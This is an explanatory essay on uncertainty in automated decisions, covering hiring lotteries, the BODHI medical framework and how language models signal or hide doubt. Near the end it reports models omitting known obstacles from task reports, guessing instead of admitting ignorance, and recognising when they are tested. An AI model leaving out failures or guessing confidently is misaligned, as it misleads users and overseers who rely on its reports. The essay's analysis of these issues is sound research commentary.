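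To learn this, a developer needs past cases with the human's decision, the model's prediction and the true answer. A hospital can often get the true answer from a later biopsy, but an employer seldom can get it because of the selective labels problem. If the employer's recruiters predict who will be hired as poorly as those Li and colleagues studied, referring a doubtful applicant to them would satisfy a rule requiring human review but do little to help the applicant.

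### A matching chance of the top place

A radiologist can correctly diagnose every patient whose case the system defers, but a recruiter with one vacancy can hire only one person. Even after a careful review, two candidates may be almost equally strong.

Singh, Kempe and Joachims (2021), in *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty*, argue that a candidate with some chance of being the best should have a matching chance of the top place. For longer lists, they require that

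P(a candidate is placed in the top k) ≥ φ × P(the candidate is truly among the best k).

The number φ, from 0 to 1, sets how strictly the rule applies. Suppose candidate A has a 60% chance of being better than candidate B. An ordinary ranking always puts A first, so B has no chance of the job despite a 40% chance of being the better candidate. When φ is 1, A comes first 60% of the time and B 40%. When φ is 0.5, B must come first at least 20% of the time.

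The lottery makes the employer's choices less accurate. If the employer always picks A, it gets the better candidate 60% of the time. With the full lottery, this falls to 52% (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). If it picks B 20% of the time, the figure is 56%.

Singh and colleagues present their principle as an axiom, which they cannot prove, and support it by comparing it with the usual practice. They say that choosing an applicant with a grade average of 3.91 over one with 3.90 is close to a random choice, except that the employer has a rule to point to. The applicant with 3.90 also loses every time the two compete, which wouldn't happen if the choice were random.

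An employer could run the lottery by drawing one plausible level of merit for each candidate and sorting the candidates by the results. The hiring prototype of Nair and colleagues already makes such draws to build its rank sets, then averages them. If it showed recruiters a single draw instead, the applicant with the unusual certificate, who ranked 51st after averaging, would come first half the time. Those odds would be fair only if the spread of her scores reflected her real chance of being the best, and masking does not establish that.

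The rule also gives an employer a much stronger reason to learn about minority candidates when little is known about them. In an example from Singh and colleagues, with numbers added here, a job site has one majority candidate of merit 1 and ten minority candidates. The site's data show that one of the ten has merit 1.1 and the other nine have none, but not which one is the best. An ordinary site recommends the majority candidate, so it would gain only 0.1 from finding the best person. A site that follows the rule strictly must pick one of the ten at random, for an average merit of 0.11, so it would gain 0.99. The example also shows a flaw in the strict rule. Nine times in ten, the site passes over someone nearly as good as the best and recommends someone with no merit, because the rule is based only on who is better, not by how much.

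### Lotteries for scarce opportunities

In *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) base their case for randomizing on the philosopher John Broome's idea of a claim, something a person is owed as a matter of fairness. Two people with equal claims to one kidney cannot both have it, but a lottery gives each a chance, which Broome considers the next best thing. If equal claims deserve equal chances, he argues, it is implausible that a slightly weaker claim deserves none. He therefore favours a lottery weighted by the strength of each claim.

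Their other argument is about repeated refusal. Suppose four employers use the same scores and all refuse an applicant who falls just below their cut-offs. If each employer instead gave her an even chance in its own draw, the probability of four refusals would be 1 in 16. The draws must be separate, because if a vendor drew once and reused the result, as pymetrics reuses game results, she would still face an even chance of refusal by all four.

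The philosopher Brad Hooker objected to Broome that a lottery will sometimes reject the better candidate. In Jain and colleagues' version of the objection, one patient has a 99% chance of surviving with a new kidney, another has a 1% chance, and it would be very unfair if the second patient won. They respond by proposing a partial lottery. An employer with 50 interviews could give 25 to the top 25 candidates and draw names for the other 25 from the next 50 candidates, so that nobody far below the cut-off displaces someone far above it.

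They tested this on Swiss records of 78,294 unemployed people, aiming to help those who would otherwise be out of work for at least a year. When they chose the quarter of people with the highest predictions, 63.3% of those chosen were out of work for that long. The partial lottery lowered the figure by 0.8 percentage points. In separate simulations with more than two decision-makers, giving up about 2% of the expected benefit cut the share of people whom everyone refused by more than 20%. The losses are small because predictions near the cut-off hardly distinguish people. Candidates ranked 26th to 50th may well object, though, because they lose a guaranteed interview.

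Accountability is a harder problem. Singh and colleagues note that an outsider can check thousands of repeated draws with statistics, but can't tell from a single decision whether the employer drew fairly or kept drawing until it got the result it wanted. A public draw, or a random number that someone else fixed in advance, would help. The weights would still need auditing, since a biased model gives worse odds to the people it underrates. An applicant who loses the draw learns nothing about how to do better next time, although being told they were 0.1 points short may be no more useful.

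Neither research team asked applicants whether they would accept a random draw. Jain and colleagues point out that schools, medical schools and hospitals allocating COVID-19 treatments have used lotteries, but that is only evidence of what institutions will do. Singh and colleagues concede that a coin toss is fair beforehand and unequal afterwards, which may be why randomness seems more natural when the stakes are low and the draw is repeated. Their own trial met both conditions. At a 2020 conference, 248 people used paper recommendations with random draws and 213 used ordinary ones. The draws roughly halved the number of papers in the lowest band of exposure, and users in both groups looked at about 10.8 pages on average. Users with the random draws read fewer abstracts, an average of 2.7 against 3.7, but the sample was too small to tell whether the difference was due to chance.

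Lotteries also suit only some decisions. Jain and colleagues reject them in criminal justice, where each defendant is entitled to a judgement on the facts and does not compete with the others. Loans are a borderline case. If a bank can afford to lend to everyone who meets its standard, its applicants aren't rivals and the argument from scarcity is weak. The random grey band that Knowles and colleagues suggest would then have to be justified by what the bank learns from it.

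### When one group's records are thin

Deferral and lotteries become more complicated when the system is more uncertain about some groups than others. Suppose the candidates in a pool score one point apart. An applicant whose score could be off by three points either way has about seven possible ranks, while one whose score could be off by 12 has about 25. The second applicant may belong to a group with few past cases, or her file may lack a standard item. *Fairness in Ranking under Disparate Uncertainty* (Rastogi and Joachims, 2023) gives the example of students who have no grades in advanced courses because their schools don't offer them.

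Whether ordering people by expected value harms a group the model is uncertain about depends on how many places there are. Suppose two groups each have 100 applicants, 50 of them suitable. In the first group, the model gives 50 people a 0.9 probability of being suitable and the other 50 a probability of 0.1. It can't distinguish between members of the second group, so it gives them all 0.5. With 50 interviews, the employer sees only people from the first group, and all 50 suitable people in the second miss out. With 150 interviews, the employer sees everyone in the second group and turns away five suitable people from the first. Uncertainty pulls estimates towards the middle, which hurts suitable people when places are scarce and helps them when places are plentiful.

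Competitive selection usually involves scarcity. In an example from Rastogi and Joachims, 12,000 students apply for 500 college places. The model gives 1,000 students from the majority group a 0.9 chance of being qualified, the other 9,000 majority students a 0.01 chance, and all 2,000 minority students a 0.1 chance. These probabilities can be perfectly calibrated for both groups. But staff who read the files from the highest probability down will fill all the places before they open any minority applications, even though about 200 minority students are qualified.

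Their alternative, Equal-Opportunity Ranking, builds the list one person at a time. At each step it takes the top remaining candidate from whichever group keeps the share of qualified people reviewed as equal as possible between the two groups. In the ordinary order, the college's staff find 500 qualified students after reading about 556 files. Under the alternative, they have to read about 1,300 files to find 500, about 416 from the majority group and 84 from the minority group. Reading in random order would take about 5,000 files. If the staff had time for only 556 files, they would find just 213 qualified students under the alternative. It therefore suits a college that can pay for more reading much better than a recruiter who will look at only 50 profiles.

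Rastogi and Joachims assume that human reviewers recognise every qualified candidate and have no bias. If reviewers missed half the qualified minority students, the college would admit 42 people from the extra 840 minority files it read. The method also uses each person's group to set the order, although it applies the same rule to both groups.

An organisation might instead give extra review only to the group the model is uncertain about. That helps people whose files make them look worse than they are, and it produces new data that can improve the model. But members of that group also wait longer and face another test, which gives a prejudiced reviewer another chance to reject them. This difference can arise in medical systems without anyone intending it. Zhang and colleagues found that the average number of cancer types on the list differed by race and sex, so some groups would go to a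 pathologist more often. Compared with the original model using the same conformal method at a 90% target, TRUECAM shrank the racial gap by 42.2% in one dataset and 27.4% in another, but did not close it.

A lottery among unusual people may not help them either. Jain and colleagues tried one in the Swiss data for the fifth of people who least resembled the rest. The ordinary ranking gave this fifth only 1% to 3% of the places, and the lottery shared out those same places among them, so more of them had a chance but the group as a whole got no more help.

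An employer could avoid singling out a group by reviewing everyone whose rank set crosses the cut-off. People with thin records would still get most of the reviews, because wide rank sets cross the cut-off more often, but a conventional applicant whose rank set crosses it would get one too. The rule would miss anyone whose score is stable but wrong.

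## How does the medical version work, and what has it shown?

An image classifier can withhold its answer when its confidence in reading a scan is low. A language model that advises a doctor can also ask for missing information. Leo Anthony Celi's group at MIT built its framework, BODHI, largely around asking such questions. It aims to keep doctors from accepting wrong diagnoses that an AI system presents with confidence. This work is separate from that of Knowles and colleagues.

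The name BODHI has two expansions. Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues published the design in *PLOS Digital Health* in January 2026, where BODHI stands for Bridging, Open, Discerning, Humble and Inquiring. Arslan and colleagues published the test that March in *BMJ Health & Care Informatics*, under the title *An Engineering Framework for Curiosity Driven and Humble AI in Clinical Decision Support*. They expand the name as Balanced, Open-minded, Diagnostic, Humble and Inquisitive.

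### Curiosity and humility at the bedside

The design paper opens with HECTOR, a largely fictional system that reads the chest X-ray of a 78-year-old with fluid retention and wheezing. HECTOR gives a junior doctor a 72% probability of pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs), plus or minus 11 points. When the doctor asks what it is unsure about, HECTOR highlights a patch in the lower left lung and warns that its training data came mostly from younger patients.

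In BODHI, curiosity means seeking more information when a case is ambiguous and checking whether the training data suits the patient. Humility means estimating uncertainty, recognising unfamiliar cases and handing decisions to a human when necessary. Each is meant to limit the other, so that the system neither explores recklessly nor becomes too cautious to be useful. BODHI's curiosity is closer to what Knowles and colleagues call scepticism, since both lead the system to request another fact about the person. What Knowles and colleagues call curiosity, which involves trial acceptances, has no counterpart in BODHI.

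Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues support the design partly with history. They argue that a lack of curiosity and humility contributed to American eugenics, the Tuskegee syphilis study and the marketing of thalidomide, while acknowledging that racism and power were also to blame. Thalidomide fits this argument best, because the manufacturers sold it with incomplete safety data. The Tuskegee investigators knew that they were denying men an effective treatment, so a better estimate of uncertainty would not have stopped them. The paper also gives examples from animals. Rats look for more information before a difficult choice, which is at least similar to what BODHI does. Bonobos help strangers, but this seems more like generosity than awareness of one's limits.

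HECTOR's warning about younger patients would be hard to produce. The system would have to detect that a patient is unlike its training data, and the methods that Wizgall and colleagues tested often failed when only the combination of features was unusual. The design paper lists such detection as a requirement, but it synthesizes existing research and does not test any system.

### One patient, two matrices

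BODHI chooses how to respond by placing each case in a grid with four regions. In the design paper, one axis is the complexity of the case and the other is the stakes, from negligible harm to death or irreversible injury. On the project's website, MIT Critical Data's *BODHI Framework*, the grid is now called the Virtue Activation Matrix, and its axes are complexity and the model's confidence. The website's text still says the matrix balances uncertainty against stakes, although stakes are no longer on either axis.

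The table shows how each version of the grid would handle the case of HECTOR's patient if she had come to the clinic three times before that X-ray. The details of those earlier visits are invented.

| What the doctor reports | Complexity and stakes | Design paper's response | Model's confidence | Later matrix's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her ankles swell after she starts a blood-pressure tablet known to cause swelling | Low, low | Carry on with few prompts | High | Proceed and monitor |
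| The swelling continues after she stops the tablet, but she feels well and takes six other drugs | High, low | Ask questions | Low | Escalate and reframe |
| She is suddenly gasping and coughing up pink froth, a textbook sign of pulmonary oedema | Low, high | Pass the decision to a human | High | Proceed and monitor |
| She has fluid retention, wheezing and an ambiguous X-ray | High, high | Ask questions, then escalate or defer | Low | Escalate and reframe |

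The later matrix has two other responses. If the model were confident about the swelling on the second visit, the response would be "watchful and alternatives", and the model should offer other explanations alongside its answer. If the doctor's note on the first visit had left out the name of the new tablet, the case would still be simple but the model would be unsure. The response would then be "clarify and review", and the model should ask which tablet the patient takes.

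The change of axes affects safety. The later matrix escalates a harmless but puzzling case and puts a textbook emergency in the same region as swollen ankles. Under the design paper's version, the emergency would go to a human however clear the diagnosis seemed, because a mistake could kill the patient. The engineering version also instructs the model to look for "red flags" that require escalation. That may well catch a patient who is coughing up froth, but the protection would then come from the list of red flags rather than the matrix.

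### A self-check and two prompts

To use the later matrix, the system needs an estimate of its own confidence. It gets this from the Epistemic Virtue Score, which Janan Arslan and Kurt Benke of the University of Melbourne developed. MIT News gives no formula but describes the score as a check that the system's confidence is appropriate for the uncertainty and complexity of the case. If the system is more confident than the evidence supports, it can pause, request a test or more of the patient's history, or recommend a specialist.

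A check like this needs an independent measure of what the evidence supports. If the same model supplies both the confidence and the measure, an overconfident model can pass its own check. This is a real risk for BODHI because it works by prompting, without retraining. The Brighter Side of News' *MIT researchers look to create a more 'humble' AI* mentions benchmarking work in which even accurate models expressed almost the same confidence in their wrong answers as in their right ones. Such a model would have poor discrimination, so asking it how sure it is would do little to put cases in the right region of the matrix.

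The prompting has two passes. In the first, the model classifies the task, estimates its uncertainty, identifies gaps in the information, writes one or two clarifying questions and notes any red flags. In the second, it receives the original message and its own analysis, and writes the reply that the doctor sees, with instructions to include the questions from the first pass. PyPI's *BODHI*, the download page for the group's software, lists what the first pass should produce: an assessment, uncertainties, questions, red flags and safe advice. These are all text, with no numerical score.

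A later release on PyPI strengthens the instruction ("actively ask") and adds another to be specific about doses and timing. In its example, a user types "I have chest pain". The software asks whether the user is short of breath but, in the same reply, before the user can answer, recommends 325 mg of aspirin for anyone who isn't allergic. Aspirin is sensible for a suspected heart attack but dangerous if the pain comes from a tear in the aorta.

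### What happened on 200 written cases

Arslan and colleagues tested BODHI on 200 cases from HealthBench Hard, the most difficult part of an OpenAI medical benchmark. They ran two small OpenAI models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini, on every case with five random seeds each (the numbers that start a model's random choices), for a total of 2,000 observations. The Brighter Side of News gives the scores with and without BODHI.

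| Measure | GPT-4.1-mini alone | GPT-4.1-mini with BODHI | GPT-4o-mini alone | GPT-4o-mini with BODHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with a clarifying question | 7.8% | 97.3% | 0.0% | 73.5% |
| Overall quality score | 2.5% | 19.1% | 0.0% | 2.2% |

Both models asked far more questions, but only GPT-4.1-mini's overall score rose much, and it still earned just 19.1% of the available points.

HealthBench's grading partly explains the gain. For each conversation, doctors wrote a list of criteria, with points for things a good reply should include and penalties for things it shouldn't. A language model checks the reply against the list, and the score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible. For example, a list might give 7 points for asking how long the pain has lasted, 5 for explaining when to call an ambulance and 3 for plain language, with a penalty of 8 for an unsafe dose. A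 reply in plain language that explains when to call an ambulance but recommends the unsafe dose earns 5 + 3 − 8, or 0 out of 15. If it also asks how long the pain has lasted, it earns 7 out of 15, or 47%, even though it still recommends the unsafe dose.

HealthBench gives points for seeking context, so some of BODHI's gain must come from asking questions. Those points are reasonable, because doctors chose the criteria and a good adviser does ask. But the benchmark grades a single reply and nobody answers the questions, so it can't show whether the answers would have led to a better diagnosis.

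GPT-4o-mini's result suggests that questions alone do not earn many points, since it asked questions in nearly three-quarters of its replies and gained only 2.2 points. But that figure may understate the gain, because HealthBench reports a negative average as zero. A model that rose from −10% to 2.2% would appear to gain 2.2 points instead of 12.2.

BODHI also lowered communication quality scores by roughly 12 points for both models. The researchers argue that confident statements sound more polished than replies full of hedges and questions, and that the benchmark may penalise the behaviour that makes medical AI safer. They may be right, but it is awkward to doubt this score while trusting the same benchmark when it gives credit for asking questions. Doctors could settle the matter by reading both kinds of reply and reporting which they found clearer.

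Earlier results make the size of the gain harder to judge. The first release of the software on PyPI listed a rise from 0.0% to 24.2% on HealthBench Hard, without naming the model. It may have been GPT-4o-mini, which appears in that page's code example and also scored 0.0% without BODHI in the published test. If so, its gain shrank from 24.2 points to 2.2, which different prompts or a different sample of cases could explain. The release also listed a smaller rise, from 85.0% to 88.3%, on the part of HealthBench whose criteria doctors had validated by consensus. Later releases dropped the table of results.

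### Why the effect sizes are so large

Arslan and colleagues also report the results as Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the results vary:

d = (average with BODHI − average without) / standard deviation

By convention, 0.8 counts as a large effect. For GPT-4.1-mini, d was 11.56 for overall quality, 16.38 for asking questions and 5.80 for hedging.

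A gain of 16.6 points and a d of 11.56 imply a standard deviation of 16.6 / 11.56, or about 1.4 points. Scores for individual cases run from below zero to 100%, so they would normally vary far more than that. The figure makes sense if the researchers averaged the 200 cases in each run and measured how much those averages varied between runs. For example, if individual scores had a standard deviation of 30 points, averages of 200 scores would have one of about 30/√200, or 2.1 points. The same gain would then give a d of about 0.55 across cases and about 8 across averages.

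The figures for questions support this explanation. If each reply either contains a question or doesn't, the percentages determine the standard deviation. It is √(0.078 × 0.922), or 0.27, without BODHI and √(0.973 × 0.027), or 0.16, with it. The combined standard deviation is about 0.22, which gives a d of 0.895 / 0.22, or roughly 4, a quarter of the published value.

A d of 4 is still very large, and the difference between 7.8% and 97.3% is clear without a statistical test. The published values mainly show that the averages hardly changed from run to run. They don't mean that BODHI improved a typical reply by more than 11 times the usual difference between replies. The five runs also used the same 200 cases, so their agreement is weak evidence about how BODHI would do on other cases.

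### Is it humble to ask almost every time?

The rise from 7.8% to 97.3% could mean that the model got better at detecting when it lacked information. It could also mean that the model followed instructions, since the first prompt requires it to write questions and the second tells it to ask them. GPT-4o-mini, given the same prompts, asked questions less often, which could reflect better judgement about when to ask or a weaker ability to follow instructions.

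MIT Critical Data responds that models "should be asking nearly always" on these cases. This may be true of HealthBench Hard, whose conversations are difficult partly because important facts are missing. Arslan and colleagues also describe the questions as appropriate. But if almost every case needs a question, the test can't show whether a model asks because it has judged the case well or because it asks by habit.

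Suppose a benchmark had 100 cases with a vital fact missing and 100 with everything the doctor needed. A system with good judgement might ask a question in 95 of the incomplete cases and 10 of the complete ones, while an indiscriminate system might ask in 97 of each. If the test used only the incomplete cases, the indiscriminate system would score higher. Including the complete cases would also test whether the matrix has any effect, because routine cases are supposed to get an answer with few prompts.

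Hedging has the same problem, because including "I may be wrong" in every reply doesn't help a doctor decide which replies to check. The design paper separates useful humility from "self-abasing hesitation" and calls for precision when the system is confident. Starke, Drogt and Jongsma, in *Computer Says*, an editorial in the *American Journal of Bioethics*, likewise hold that humility does not mean playing down one's expertise without good reason. By that standard, a doctor needs to know whether the models expressed doubt when it was warranted, but BODHI's test measured only how much doubt they expressed.

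The comparison with unmodified models also doesn't rule out that much of the gain could come from adding one sentence that tells the model to ask about missing facts. The software's single-pass mode would make part of this easy to test.

The website's claims go further than these results support. It calls the results preliminary but labels the curiosity and humility modules "Validated". It gives the same label to a module that detects sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. It mentions a documented reduction in sycophancy but gives no figure, and PyPI's page for the later release lists resistance to sycophancy as a future direction.

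### From written cases to hospitals

The two models were old by late 2026. OpenAI released GPT-4o-mini in July 2024 and GPT-4.1-mini in April 2025. BODHI would help a newer model less if that model already asks questions. Newer models also make fewer mistakes. A chart from OpenAI shows an error rate on HealthBench Hard of 15.8% for GPT-4o, the larger relative of GPT-4o-mini, and 1.6% for gpt-5-thinking.

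However, models still have the problem that BODHI addresses. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026) describes an April 2026 study in which Marc Succi of Harvard Medical School and his colleagues gave 29 written cases to 21 models. The models were often much better at naming the final diagnosis than at keeping a broad list of possibilities while the evidence was incomplete. A prompt that makes a model list its uncertainties could help and would be worth testing on those models.

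Written cases also leave out the person who has to answer the questions. Salisbury (2026), in *AI medical chatbots*, contrasts ChatGPT's score of more than 95% on the US medical licensing exam with a study in which chatbots talking to real people reached the right diagnosis in 35% of cases. Patients may misunderstand a question or forget a symptom, and a busy doctor may skip the question. If a doctor consults the system about 30 patients in a day and each reply includes one or two questions, the doctor has 30 to 60 questions to deal with. Whether they are worth the time depends on how many change a decision.

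BODHI's escalation rule also assumes that a human will do better with difficult cases. Managed Healthcare Executive reports a trial in Pakistan in which 58 doctors worked through six written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 71.4% on diagnostic reasoning, against 42.6% for those without. The model alone scored higher than either group overall, but doctors using it outperformed it in about a third of cases. Unlike a system that has learned to defer, one that escalates whenever a case is complex and its confidence is low does not estimate whether a particular doctor would do better with a particular patient.

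Maximin Lange, a co-author of both BODHI papers, accepts that the framework is still a research project tested only on written cases. He told Managed Healthcare Executive that the next step is to try it with clinicians in their daily work. He thinks the system should have to show its uncertainty, because a doctor on a busy shift cannot keep second-guessing a tool that sounds certain. He also wants human judgement to remain the final check, since doctors who use one AI to check another may only be comparing hallucinations.

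According to MIT News, Celi's team is building the framework into systems based on MIMIC, a database of patient records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, and introducing it to clinicians at Beth Israel Lahey Health. The medical centre belongs to that hospital group, so the first doctors to use these systems may see patients much like those in the training data. That is a sensible place to start, but it is a weak test of whether the system detects unfamiliar patients. Celi points out that databases like MIMIC leave out many people with little access to care, including people in rural areas, so a rural hospital would be a harder test of HECTOR's warning.

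## Do current language models say when they do not know?

BODHI prompts a language model to write down its uncertainties before it replies to a doctor. This can help only if the model has some signal of which answers are doubtful and its reply conveys that signal to the doctor. Language models have such signals, but they are much less reliable at putting them into words.

### Three sources of a signal

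A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability and then picks one. The probabilities of the tokens it picked are the cheapest signal of doubt. Suppose a model writes "Nouakchott", the capital of Mauritania, as three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8. The probability of the whole name is their product, 0.36. Long answers have smaller products than short ones, so researchers often use perplexity, which adjusts for the number of tokens, T:

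perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T)^(−1/T)

Here it is 0.36^(−1/3), or about 1.41. A model that was certain of every token would have a perplexity of 1.

In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) point out that companies selling access to their models usually hide token probabilities. These probabilities also mix uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about the phrasing, since a model can split probability between "Nouakchott" and "The capital is Nouakchott" without being uncertain about the city. And a model that reasons at length before replying may give its final words a probability near 1 simply because it already chose them during its reasoning.

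Another approach is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Semantic entropy does this by grouping the replies by meaning and calculating the entropy of the groups. Suppose someone asks a model ten times when a small hospital opened. Six replies give 1962, three give 1964 and one gives 1971. The semantic entropy is

−(0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) = 0.442 + 0.521 + 0.332,

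or about 1.30 bits. The grouping is important because ten replies with ten different wordings would have an entropy of 3.32 bits if each wording counted separately, even if they all gave 1962. With grouping, that case has an entropy of zero. The method needs only the model's replies, but it costs about ten times as much as asking once. It also misses any mistake that the model makes every time. If the hospital opened in 1926 and all ten replies give 1962, the entropy is still zero.

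The last approach is to ask the model how confident it is, for example on a scale from 0 to 100. This takes little compute and works with any model, but the model generates the number the way it learned to generate any other text, so the number may not match the other two signals.

### A signal that the wording leaves out

Tao and colleagues compared these signals with the model's ordinary wording. They paid people to rate how confident thousands of hedged sentences sounded, then trained a small model to turn any sentence into a confidence score. This let them calculate an AUROC for the wording. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. These are the results for gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model, on three sets of factual questions.

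| Signal | SimpleQA | NQ-Open | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary wording | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Wording when told to hedge if unsure | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Stated confidence | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Agreement between repeated answers | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.78 |

On SimpleQA, the hardest of the three sets, someone reading the model's ordinary replies would have done slightly worse than chance at picking out the wrong ones. But when the model was wrong, its repeated answers disagreed more, and it gave lower numbers when asked how confident it was.

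A model's uncertainty can go unstated because it is spread over many possible replies and the user sees only one. In the hospital example, the model gives 1962 about 60% of the time and 1964 about 30%, and it can state either date fluently without a hedge. To write "it was probably 1962", the model must have learned to convert that spread into a hedge, and learning to predict text doesn't guarantee this. Most sentences in an encyclopaedia have no hedge, whether or not a model can recall the fact in them.

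Asking a model how confident it is helps only partly. On SimpleQA, gpt-oss-120b's stated confidence was fairly good for ranking its answers by how likely they were to be correct, but it had a calibration error of 0.56, so it was typically far from the model's actual accuracy.

Other models behave differently. The ordinary wording of gpt-5-mini had an AUROC of 0.76 on SimpleQA, slightly better than its repeated answers. On the other two sets, the wording scored only 0.54 and 0.57, while repeated answers scored 0.71 and 0.81. Tao and colleagues counted a refusal as zero confidence, so a model that often declines hard questions can score well even if it hedges poorly.

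### Does "probably" mean anything in particular?

A model might use hedges consistently but differently from people. If it wrote "perhaps" whenever it was 90% sure and "I think" whenever it was 60% sure, people would misread it at first, but they could learn what each phrase meant. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether models have this kind of consistency. They gave 13 models 11 sets of questions and told them to use at most one hedge per sentence when uncertain.

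For each sentence, they collected more replies to the same question and measured confidence as the share of those replies that did not contradict the sentence. They then averaged the confidence of all sentences containing a given hedge. If a model writes "probably" in three sentences with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, its value for "probably" is 0.8.

These values were fairly consistent within one set of questions and less consistent across sets. For GPT-5, the value of a hedge on one set predicted the confidence of new sentences with an average error of 0.11 on the same set and 0.26 on a different set. For most models, a hedge such as "probably" also tended to go with higher confidence on sets where the model was more accurate.

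Gemini 3.1 Pro did better, with errors of 0.08 and 0.12, but partly because the values of its hedges varied by only about 8% of their average. If that average were 0.8, a typical hedge would be about 0.06 away from it, which is too small a difference for a reader to use.

For all but one of the models Liu and Cohan tested, whether the model hedged at all was a more dependable clue than which hedge it chose. They measured how consistently each model ranked its hedges with a correlation, where 1 means the same order on every set of questions. When they counted the absence of a hedge as one of the markers, most models were consistent, with Qwen3-32B scoring 0.88 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.86. Without it, those scores fell to 0.27 and 0.39. The exception was a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, which was unaffected.

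Agreement between replies is only an indirect measure of what a model knows, so a model that is consistently wrong could also score well here. The models in both studies were no longer the newest by late 2026.

### How often the newest models guess

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, has a benchmark for guessing called AA-Omniscience. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the current version as 3,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. Another language model grades each reply as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as

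incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted).

This is a rate of guessing. Among the questions the model did not answer correctly, it measures how often the model gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it did not know. It leaves out lucky guesses because they count as correct answers.

*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports November guessing rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had a rate of 50% in late October. Two Google models had far lower rates, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

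A low rate is easy to achieve by answering nothing, so it needs to be read alongside accuracy. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. If g is the guess rate as a fraction and S the net score, the percentage of correct answers is

(S + 100g) / (1 + g).

Gemini 4 Carbon has a net score of 54, so its accuracy is (54 + 11) / 1.11, or about 59%. Opus 5.5 has a net score of 48, which gives an accuracy of about 65%. Gemini 4 Argon was outside the top three, whose lowest score was 46, so its accuracy must be below 49%. Artificial Analysis ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second in accuracy, behind Claude Fable 5.2 and so above Opus 5.5.

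| Model | Guess rate | Right answers per 100 questions | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | More than Opus 5.5 | Up to about 20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | About 65 | About 17 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | About 59 | About 5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | Fewer than 49 | 2 to 4 |

Opus 5.5 answered about six more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon, but it also gave about 13 more wrong answers. Gemini 4 Argon gave the fewest wrong answers of the four models but left the most questions unanswered. A model can be even more cautious without knowing much. In September, on the previous version of the test, Artificial Analysis found the lowest guess rate, 1%, in MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

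Guessing has become less common. When Artificial Analysis launched the test in November 2025, it reported that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The rate of guessing fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy (Artificial Analysis, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's rate was 59%, but it was measured after the firm replaced the test's questions, removing those that most models could already answer. The firm warns against comparing the two versions, so the higher figure does not show that GPT-6.2 Astra guesses more than GPT-6 Astra did.

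Companies' own figures can look very different. In September 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's web page announcing GPT-6 Astra first gave the model's hallucination rate as 4.2%, then as 2%. OpenAI said it had corrected the numbers to give its best estimate of the model's performance. Neither figure is comparable with the 51% from Artificial Analysis, which is based only on questions the model failed to answer correctly. A model that answers 98 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on the other two is wrong 2% of the time but has a guess rate of 100%.

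That choice of denominator can make a model look worse when it improves. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and declines the other 20. Its guess rate is 20/40, or 50%. If its developer then improves it so that it correctly answers the 20 questions it had declined, its guess rate becomes 20/20, or 100%, although it still gets only 20 wrong. The firm's overall index of model intelligence gives accuracy a weight of 10% and the absence of guessing a weight of 5%, so the improved model would get 8 points from the test, while the original would get 6 + 2.5, or 8.5. This is an extreme case, but it is a good reason to look at the number of wrong answers as well as the guess rate.

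### Leaving out what went wrong

Many people now give language models whole tasks, such as fixing a program or assembling a report from a folder of files. A model that cannot open one of the files should say so. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention such obstacles than GPT-6 Astra did. Adding instructions to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

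Omitting an obstacle differs from guessing at a date because the model has already encountered the obstacle during its work. It needs no measure of entropy to detect the obstacle and only has to report it. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the system card, repeats OpenAI's description of the obstacles as "known". It also discusses OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of recognising when it is being tested, which makes it harder to infer from these tests how often the model omits obstacles in ordinary use.

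An unreported omission may be worse than a wrong answer for the person relying on the work. If a recruiter asks for a summary of 50 applications and the model leaves out three damaged files without reporting it, the recruiter has no reason to go back to those three applicants.

### Why guessing pays

Language models often guess instead of saying they do not know, largely because of how developers and testers score them. In 2025, Adam Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it.

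Suppose a model can answer 60 of 100 questions and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it answers "I don't know" to the other 40, it scores 60. If it guesses, it gets four of them right on average and scores 64, which places it higher on the leaderboard despite the 36 wrong answers.

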